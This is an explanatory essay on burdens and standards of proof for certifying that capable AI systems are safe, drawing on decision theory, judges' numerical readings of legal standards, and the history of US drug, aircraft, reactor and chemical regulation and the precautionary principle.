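# Who certifies that an AI system's risks are manageable, and by what standard of proof

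## What it means to be confident before proceeding

A certifier is a person or body that must judge something safe enough before it can go ahead. Drug regulators do this for medicines, and aviation authorities do it for aircraft. Public debate over whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have a certifier too, and what it should demand, became widespread in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, asked developers to build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. On its own, that sentence leaves out how strong the evidence has to be, whose confidence counts, and what happens to a system if nobody can decide.

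The letter gives partial answers elsewhere. The signatories wanted shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with independent outside experts auditing and overseeing those protocols. They did not explain who would choose the experts, or whether the experts could stop a system by withholding their agreement. A footnote makes the standard less clear by citing as precedent a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Reasonable doubt concerns the strength of the evidence, whereas unreasonable risk concerns the amount of danger. A buyer can be certain that a car carries a small risk of death and still find that risk reasonable. As for what happens if nobody can decide, the signatories proposed a pause of at least six months, with a government moratorium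 if companies did not agree to one quickly. They did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months.

### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker accepts a claim. Lawyers often use "burden of proof" for both, but a legislature can change either one without changing the other. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of court rules, assumes a court that cannot investigate and must rely on the evidence the parties bring. If neither side brings any, the plaintiff loses when the burden is on the plaintiff, and moving the burden to the defendant reverses the result.

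The higher the standard of proof, the more the outcome depends on who has to meet it. Suppose that a regulator and a developer look at the same test results for a new system and agree that it is 70% likely to be safe. If the developer must show that the system is safe, to a standard of 95%, the developer falls short and the system is stopped. If the regulator must show that the system is unsafe, also to a standard of 95%, the system goes ahead, because the probability that it is unsafe is only 30%. The outcome depends on who has the burden in this way at every probability of safety between 5% and 95%. With a standard of just over 50%, the burden matters only when the system is about as likely to be safe as unsafe.

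*Allocation of Burdens* (2018), part of a textbook on American evidence law, lists three grounds on which courts assign the burden of proof: policy, possession of the evidence, and probabilities. Courts are reluctant to make a party prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". A developer that trained and tested a system knows far more about it than any outsider, which is a good reason to place the burden on the developer. Probabilities may support the opposite choice, because if nearly all new products turn out to be harmless, requiring every maker to prove it creates a lot of work and adds little safety.

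The burden and standard of proof presuppose that the certifier reaches a decision. The default outcome is what happens to the system if the certifier says nothing or cannot decide. A civil court has to find for one side or the other, but a certifier can often ask for another study or simply wait. Delay amounts to refusal if the law forbids a system until it is approved, and to approval if the law permits the system until someone objects. The default can also undo the burden of proof. If a statute required developers to prove safety but treated silence after a deadline as consent, an overworked certifier would let through systems that nobody had found to be safe.

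### The decision threshold

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple answer to how high the standard of proof should be. Let p be the probability that a system is safe, L the loss from proceeding with an unsafe system, and B the loss from stopping a safe one, which is mainly benefits that people never receive. Assume that the two correct decisions, proceeding with a safe system and stopping an unsafe one, involve no loss.

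Proceeding goes wrong only if the system is unsafe, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. Stopping goes wrong only if the system is safe, so its expected loss is pB. Proceeding is the better choice when

pB > (1 − p)L.

Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and therefore

p > L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of safety above which proceeding has a better expected outcome than stopping. It depends only on the ratio of L to B.

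| Size of L | Decision threshold | Greatest tolerable chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 times B | about 0.91 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 times B | about 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |

The step from 0.91 to 0.999 looks small on the page, but it cuts the tolerable chance of error by a factor of 91.

The 2023 signatories wanted confidence to grow with the size of a system's potential effects. The formula supports this only if the possible harm grows faster than the possible benefit, B. If a system is ten times as dangerous but also has ten times the potential benefit, the threshold stays the same.

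The formula comes from John Kaplan, a law professor who proposed it in 1968 as an account of how juries should decide. As set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt, multiplied by the harm of acquitting a guilty person, exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm of convicting an innocent one. *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), an article in an Australian law review, derives the same result. Replacing "guilty" with "safe" and "convict" with "approve" turns Kaplan's rule into the one above. Günther (2026) defends the approach in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, arguing that judges should minimise the expected harm to justice and deriving a threshold for finding guilt from that aim.

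Its simplicity depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is that somebody knows the stakes. If informed estimates of L range from ten to a thousand times B, the threshold ranges from 0.91 to 0.999. A system that is 95% likely to be safe passes at the low end and fails at the high end, so two experts who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether to proceed.

The formula also assumes a single choice between yes and no. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list this as a weakness in court, where a judge usually cannot hold someone partly liable in proportion to the likelihood of guilt. Certifiers have more options, such as allowing a limited release or demanding further tests, and waiting for better information can be worth more than an immediate yes or no.

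Repeated approvals create another difficulty. If a certifier approves 100 systems, each independently 99.9% likely to be safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 9.5%. If losses merely add up, the threshold stays the same, because the benefits add up too. If one failure could end the whole series, the loss L must include everything that would have come afterwards, which moves the threshold closer to 1.

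A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, a point that scholars associate with the economist John Maynard Keynes. A certifier might assign a 95% probability of safety after ten thousand relevant tests or after an afternoon's reading, and the formula would give the same result in both cases. Some philosophers of law go further and deny that a high probability can ever amount to proof on its own. A standard of proof may therefore need to specify both how probable safety must be and how thorough the investigation must have been.

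### What judges mean by the legal standards

American courts give juries standards of proof in words rather than numbers, and three standards matter most. Preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more probable than not. It governs ordinary civil suits over money, where a mistake against either side is equally bad. Clear and convincing evidence is stricter, and courts apply it to matters such as fraud or the termination of parental rights. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. Courts demand more certainty as a wrongful finding becomes more harmful.

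Several researchers and one judge have asked what legal standards of proof mean as percentages. In *United States v. Fatico*, Judge Jack Weinstein (1978) had to decide how firmly prosecutors must prove that a man awaiting sentence was a member of the Gambino crime family, and polled the ten judges of his federal district court. All ten put "preponderance of the evidence" at or just above 50%. Nine gave figures for "beyond a reasonable doubt", ranging from 76% to 95%. One judge found the intermediate standards elusive and unhelpful. Another put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90%, higher than the same judge's figure for reasonable doubt.

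McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed federal judges across the country and received 195 completed questionnaires. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) covers a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. The last column below converts McCauliff's averages into the ratio of L to B that would justify them.

| Standard | Weinstein, range | McCauliff, average | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, average | Implied ratio of L to B |
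|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 50% to 51% | 55.33% | 54.4% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing | 60% to 75% | 74.99% | 73.4% | 3.0 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 76% to 95% | 90.28% | 90.1% | 9.3 |

The averages barely moved in three decades, but individual judges disagree widely. Of the 171 judges who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 put it at 100%. Answers varied even more for "substantial evidence", which courts use when they review the decisions of government agencies. They ranged from 10% to 100%, with an average just under 49%. Some of the judges objected that this was a standard of review, not a burden of proof, which may explain part of the spread.

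Weinstein pointed out that no court can reconstruct the past with certainty, so a court that required certainty would convict nobody. The 21 judges may not have intended this consequence of a 100% standard. Likewise, a certifier who must rule out every possibility of harm can never approve anything, however good the evidence.

Weinstein also connected the percentages to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under the formula, a harm ratio of ten to one gives 10/11, or about 91%, close to what the judges reported. This ratio compares how harmful the two errors are, not how often they occur. The number of guilty people a court frees for each innocent person it convicts depends on the strength of the evidence in the cases that reach it.

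These figures suggest a problem with using "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" as the standard. On the judges' average, a certifier could approve a system with nearly a one in ten chance of being unsafe. That is defensible if a wrongful approval is about nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but anyone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad needs 99.9% confidence that the system is safe. The certainty required might rise with the stakes. The standard American jury instruction describes a doubt that would make a prudent person hesitate in the most important affairs of life, and Weinstein read it as leaving jurors free to demand more certainty on graver questions. The certifier would still have to decide how much certainty to require.

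The experiments in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* give some support to the idea that a number would work better than a verbal standard. In mock trials that Kagehiro and Stanton ran with students in 1985, changing the legal wording of the standard made no difference to verdicts, but replacing the words with 51%, 71% or 91% did, and the higher figures produced more acquittals. The evidence on wording is mixed, since an earlier experiment with 645 students found that different definitions of reasonable doubt did affect results.

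Many judges dislike putting a number on reasonable doubt. In one case in Washington, D.C., an appeal court overturned a robbery finding because the only witness had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He had a point about false precision, because a witness's rating of her own memory is not the probability that the accused is guilty. A numerical standard is easier to compare with others and to debate, but it cannot correct a poor estimate of the probability being judged.

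### Inductive risk

A line of argument in the philosophy of science casts doubt on whether the certifier's job can be neatly divided between experts who estimate the probability that a system is safe and somebody else who decides what probability is high enough. Its central term is inductive risk, which the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced in 1965 for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

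*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is the best-known early argument that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. The first needs much more evidence because a mistake would be ethically more serious. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

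One reply is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again needs enough evidence. His answer is not wholly convincing, since an adviser can report a range or admit to being unsure of the estimate. Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines the choices scientists make before they have any probability to report.

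Her main example is a study that researchers at Dow Chemical published in 1978 on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. They dosed rats for two years and mounted slices of the animals' livers on slides. Pathologists read the female rats' slides three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The tumour counts differed between readings even though the slides were the same. In the 1990 reading, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they decided by majority vote.

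A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, which makes dioxins look safer and weakens regulation. Classing them all as malignant has the opposite effect, at a cost to industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading of the slides. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally keep either tendency from distorting the comparison, but livers exposed to the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, so an expert could tell which slides came from those doses.

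The same trade-off appears when researchers design a study. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. Larger studies reduce both errors, but Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study with 200 rats costs about $3 million. The Dow study used about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. A finding of "no observed effect" at the lowest dose therefore did not rule out an effect that regulators would care about.

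Regulators receive such results as tumour counts. They cannot see how the doubtful cases were classified, so they cannot correct for those choices. Separating the estimate from the threshold still helps, because it opens at least one value judgement to challenge, but it does not make the estimate purely technical. Inductive risk also does not justify wishful or fearful thinking. Douglas agrees with Hempel that the consequences of an error do not affect whether a given piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. They should affect how much support a person requires before acting, and how doubtful cases are settled along the way.

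How confident a certifier must be before approving a system depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose a wrongful approval would do society a thousand times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and the developer would bear all of the loss from a refusal but only a hundredth of the harm from a disaster. For the developer, a wrongful approval is then ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so it needs a 91% probability of safety to proceed, while society needs 99.9%. At 95%, an honest developer weighing only its own losses would proceed, but a certifier acting for the public would refuse.

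## 1938 to 1976: makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors are required to prove safety

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without first testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering stricter drug laws since 1933, and public anger over the deaths led it to pass one. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II* of the agency's official history. US regulators also demanded proof of safety from aircraft makers and nuclear power companies, although what they accepted as proof differed greatly. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law left it to the government to prove danger.

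### Drugs

The 1938 Act required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were safe, but weakened that requirement by making approval the default. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of the agency's historical posters. A drug could therefore reach the market because an examiner had fallen behind. Companies had submitted 13,000 applications by 1962, or more than ten a week, according to *Part III* of the FDA's history.

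Thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries and also taken by pregnant women for morning sickness, exposed the danger. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, thought the clinical evidence too thin and wanted data on long-term toxicity. To stop the application from taking effect, she had to keep declaring it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961 health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns, and thousands of cases eventually came to light. Kelsey had blocked the drug's sale, but the law gave her little control over its experimental use, and Merrell had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge. The agency later identified 17 affected births.

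The *Drug Amendments of 1962* banned the sale of any new drug without a current FDA approval. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and a company that lost could appeal to a federal court. If the agency missed its deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The FDA also had to refuse a drug if the test results "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency had too little information to tell. The amendments allowed regulators to demand animal tests before human trials and required investigators to obtain patients' consent to experimental drugs, with some exceptions.

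Manufacturers also had to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. Congress defined this phrase more strictly for drugs than most of American administrative law does. The evidence had to consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug had the effect its maker claimed. The definition specifies how thorough the investigations must be but sets no probability threshold.

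When the FDA applied the new standard to the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, it found that about a third of them were ineffective.

### The arithmetic of two trials

Because Congress had written "investigations" in the plural, the usual reading was that a company needed two successful trials. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo and compare the results. By convention they set the pass mark so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If two trials are independent, the chance that a useless drug passes both is

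0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

This is the chance that a useless drug wins approval. It differs from the chance that an approved drug is useless, which also depends on how many of the drugs tested work. The table below follows 1,000 candidate drugs, assuming that a working drug has a 90% chance of passing any one trial.

| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
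|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 2 | 405 | 0.3 | 0.08% |

A second trial is most valuable when few candidates work. It also has a price, since more working drugs fail by bad luck.

The 1-in-1,600 figure holds only if the trials do not share a flaw. Two identical trials can both measure the wrong outcome, so the FDA says in its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) that two trials of different design may be more persuasive than exact copies. The figure also assumes that the company ran only two trials. A company that ran ten and reported only the best two would have a much better chance of getting a useless drug approved.

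Congress relaxed the requirement in 1997 by allowing the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 two of the agency's top officials made this the default (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They accept that, for an inert substance, a second trial cuts the chance of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies rarely test inert substances any more, because laboratory research now shows how a drug works before large trials begin. A pivotal trial, the kind on which approval depends, can also cost $30 million to $150 million.

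In effect, they argue that drug development has moved from the upper half of the table towards the lower half. This is plausible for a cancer drug with a well-understood target, but much less so for a drug against a disease that nobody understands. The FDA makes the same distinction in its draft guidance of June 2026. It warns that a single trial at the 2.5% level may not protect adequately against false positives when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work. The agency generally expects a lone trial either to be highly persuasive or to come with strong confirmatory evidence. Former FDA officials also objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

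### Should the standard vary with the disease?

The conventional false success rate is 2.5%, for mild and fatal illnesses alike. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the rate that would harm patients least for each of 25 major causes of death. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version with the same title.

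They measured harm on a scale from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for death. The harm to each patient from approving a useless drug is its side effects, which they set at 0.07 for every drug. The harm to each patient from rejecting a working drug is the severity of the disease, which they estimated from national figures on death and disability. They also counted harm during the trial to volunteers who take a useless drug and to everyone waiting for a working one. They looked for the combination of trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. The 2015 version's results include the following.

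| Disease | Severity | Best false success rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the conventional 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for some milder ones. The reasoning is the same as for the decision threshold.

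The ranking of diseases is more reliable than the percentages. The researchers assumed that half of all candidate drugs work. If only one in ten works, the 2015 formula puts the best rate for pancreatic cancer at about 4%, which is not far from current practice. Using a single figure for side effects is also crude, since some drugs do far more damage than others. Even so, the FDA already follows the general principle. In its 2026 draft, it accepts somewhat more uncertainty about whether a drug works when a disease is life-threatening and has no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug also does harm, as critics emphasized in the decades after 1962.

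### Aircraft

American aircraft makers have needed government approval for their designs since the late 1920s. The manufacturer of a large passenger aircraft has to show that each catastrophic failure of its equipment is "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a catastrophic failure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure is extremely improbable if engineers do not expect it to happen even once while any aircraft of that design is in service. Its average probability must be about one in a billion or less per hour of flight.

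British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. Severe accidents were then happening about once in a million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Checking the combined probability of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally:

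(1 in 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

One in a billion is therefore the limit for each kind of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is higher. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 100,000 hours, for a total of 100 million hours. A kind of failure exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening in that fleet. If there were 100 such kinds of failure, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes. The FAA says that its numbers are not targets for accident rates, and that experience in service has shown the method as a whole to be acceptably safe.

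The permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. The limit is about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, which might injure passengers, and one in ten million for a "hazardous" one, which might kill a small number of them. Each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of 100, which is roughly what the decision threshold would give if each class of failure were 100 times as harmful as the one before.

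No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA does not accept a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion. These rules protect against mistakes in the estimate, which no test programme can check directly because a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. The agency also considers it unfeasible at present to put probabilities on pilots' errors. The FAA issues the certificate for the design, but it allows manufacturers' own employees to make many of the findings on its behalf.

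### Reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the government responsible for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1975 its successor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), allowed a company to operate a reactor only after finding "reasonable assurance" that operation would not endanger the public. Neither term was defined numerically, so their meaning depended on the regulator's judgement and on the courts.

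In *Citizens for Safe Power v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington considered the standard in a dispute over the Maine Yankee nuclear plant. Both sides agreed that a person who stood at the edge of the site for a year would receive about as much radiation as on a return flight between New York and Los Angeles, and that nobody had proved such doses harmless. Opponents argued that the regulator should have identified the remaining risks under the Atomic Energy Act and explained why they were acceptable. The court upheld the licence. The judges wrote that the law did not require "absolute or perfect assurances", and that neither current technology nor public policy allowed for them. They reasoned that if the mere possibility that later research might find harm could stop this plant, the regulator would have to reject every similar plant to be consistent,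 perhaps for ever.

In another case that year, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader disputed that reactors would be safe if an accident drained their coolant. The D.C. Circuit (1975) quoted the regulator's admission that it could not, and did not, "claim 'assurance' as an absolute".

Under the Maine Yankee ruling, the company had the burden of proving that its plant met the safety regulations. Once it had done so, the regulator could normally find reasonable assurance, unless opponents showed that this plant posed some special risk. This saves the regulator from reopening every scientific question for each licence application, but it relies on the regulations covering the important dangers. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but did not want the court to treat compliance with the rules as sufficient in itself.

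The regulator could also license a reactor with restrictions. It first licensed Maine Yankee for 18 months at 75% of full power, and later granted a full-power licence for 40 years.

A dispute over older reactors settled how far cost could affect the safety standard. In 1985 the NRC decided that it would generally require improvements to licensed plants only if the gain in safety was substantial and justified the expense. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Act creates two levels of protection. The NRC must set and enforce adequate protection regardless of cost. But adequate protection is "not absolute protection", and the NRC may weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to require more. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed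 cost to influence what counted as adequate.

On this reading, the NRC is not allowed to set the minimum as the decision threshold would suggest, by comparing the loss from an accident with the cost of preventing it. It still has to decide how much risk is compatible with adequate protection, and the word "adequate" gives it considerable discretion.

The NRC had put numbers on acceptable risk in its 1986 safety goals. For people living near a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of accidental death from other causes, and reactor operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. At American death rates of the time, these limits came to roughly one in two million a year for accidental death and one in 500,000 a year for cancer. The NRC treated the goals as guidance for writing its regulations and did not make them a condition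 for a licence, so "reasonable assurance" still had no numerical definition.

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator instead of the manufacturer. To restrict a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market stayed there without review. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it first and could begin production if the agency did not act. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment.

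The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos, which causes lung cancer, showed how heavy this burden was. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned nearly all products containing the mineral. Manufacturers challenged the ban, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court found that the EPA, whose view that asbestos was dangerous it did not dispute, had neither shown that milder measures would be inadequate nor justified the cost of the ban, which for some products was $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives. The EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under that part of the Act in the next 25 years.

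Drug makers had faced the opposite rule since 1962. If nobody could establish whether a drug was safe, patients went without it, whereas a chemical in the same position stayed on the market. Leaving such chemicals on the market is easier to defend when their makers have little reason to expect harm, since fully testing tens of thousands of substances would be very expensive. But the rule also protected asbestos, which was well studied and which the regulator already had strong reasons to restrict.

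In 2007, the European Union's REACH regulation moved much of the burden to industry under the slogan "no data, no market". Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. The agency checks that each registration is complete, but this does not establish that the substance is safe. For certain highly hazardous substances, a company needs authorisation for each use and must show either that it adequately controls the risks or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. For other restrictions, the authorities must still show that the risk is unacceptable.

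Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can make it, and a missed deadline no longer lets production begin. Congress had made the same change for drugs in 1962. For chemicals already in use, the EPA must still prove unreasonable risk, but it judges that risk without considering cost and no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy. In 2024 it used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

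The table sets out the four parts of each regime.

| Regime | Who bears the burden | Standard | Certifier | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 to 1962 | Manufacturer | Tests show that the drug is safe | FDA | Sale allowed after 60 days |
| US drugs since 1962 | Manufacturer | Benefits outweigh risks, with substantial evidence that the drug works | FDA | No sale |
| Aircraft systems | Manufacturer | Each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and needs more than one fault | FAA | No approval of the design |
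| Reactors | Operating company | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | NRC | No licence |
| US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | EPA | Unreasonable risk, with the least burdensome remedy | None | Existing chemicals stay on sale; production of new ones may begin after 90 days |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | Manufacturer supplies information; EPA must make a finding | Unreasonable risk is unlikely, or EPA restrictions prevent it | EPA | No production |
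| Existing US chemicals since 2016 | EPA | Unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost | None | Sale continues |
| EU chemicals, registration | Manufacturer or importer | Complete safety data | European Chemicals Agency, for completeness only | Sale normally allowed after three weeks |
| EU chemicals, authorisation | Company seeking to use the substance | Adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative | European Commission | Use may continue past the cut-off date if the company applied in time |

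## 1970s to 2008: the precautionary principle and approvals that never come

In the 1970s, West German officials were building environmental policy around the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, which called on the state to act against serious harm before scientists had established it. American law at the time left suspect chemicals on sale until the government could prove them dangerous. English speakers came to call the German idea the precautionary principle, a name that now covers a family of rules. The strictest demand so much proof of safety that approval might never come. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) traces the principle's spread from German law in the 1980s through a series of environmental treaties to the Rio Declaration of 1992.

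### Three versions

At the Rio summit, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version of the precautionary principle leaves the burden of proof on the regulator, and a government that insisted on being 95% sure of harm before acting would still comply. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, objected that hardly anyone in the disputes over climate change or genetically modified crops was asking for full certainty. People disagreed about how much to do, given what they knew and what it would cost.

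The European Commission went further in its communication of February 2000. It allowed regulators to act once a preliminary scientific evaluation had found reasonable grounds for concern, even if nobody could yet assess the risk fully. Regulators had to keep their measures proportionate and review them as the science developed. They still had the burden of proof, but a much lower standard to meet. The decision threshold supports such a low standard when the possible harm is large.

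A third version of the principle shifts the burden of proof. In January 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmental advocates met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden, rather than the public. They did not set a standard of proof. The United Nations General Assembly had adopted a stricter rule in its World Charter for Nature of 1982. For activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, the charter said that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities shall not proceed". As Stone pointed out, nobody ever fully understands the effects of anything, so following the rule literally would mean doing nothing.

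| Version | Example | Who bears the burden | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Rio, 1992 | Regulator | Anything short of full certainty of harm |
| Uncertainty justifies action | European Commission, 2000 | Regulator | Reasonable grounds for concern |
| The proponent must prove safety | Wingspread, 1998 | Proponent | Unstated; certainty of safety on the strictest reading |

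Sweden had combined the second and third versions in its chemicals law of 1973. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, regulators needed only a scientific suspicion of risk to act, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. When both sides have the same evidence, lowering the regulator's standard can have the same effect as moving the burden to the manufacturer. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means about 90% certainty, the average figure American judges give, a manufacturer fails whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, and a 10% chance of danger is a fair description of a suspicion.

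The burden still matters when there is no evidence: an untested product goes ahead under the second version and stops under the third.

### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in the early 2000s that the third version defeats itself. It forbids any step that might cause serious harm unless someone has proved that step safe, but stopping is also such a step. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market may leave patients to die of the disease it treats, and nobody can prove in advance that this won't happen. The rule therefore forbids approval, refusal and everything in between. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes this problem, in Sunstein's phrase, as a "paralysing effect". Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people noticed some dangers and overlooked others.

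A burden of proof that favours the environment cannot settle a choice between two environmental risks. In the early 1990s, opponents of nuclear power invoked the precautionary principle because of the risk of accidents and the unknown long-term hazards of nuclear waste. The OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* raises the possibility that, given climate change, the precautionary choice is now to use nuclear power. Stone gives a smaller example, the use of microbes to clean up oil spills. The microbes might spread and do damage, but so will the oil if nobody removes it.

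The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions have to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. To apply these tests, a regulator has to specify how bad a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before the principle applies. If the principle applies to any catastrophe with a scientifically plausible mechanism, for example, it recommends cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It forbids the cuts only if someone can describe a plausible way in which they would cause a catastrophe too, and somewhat slower economic growth would not be enough.

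Steel's reply works well when only one choice risks catastrophe. It is less helpful for nuclear power, where building and not building might both lead to very serious harm. The regulator would have to demand stronger evidence or greater severity until only one harm still qualified, and reasonable people will disagree about which one.

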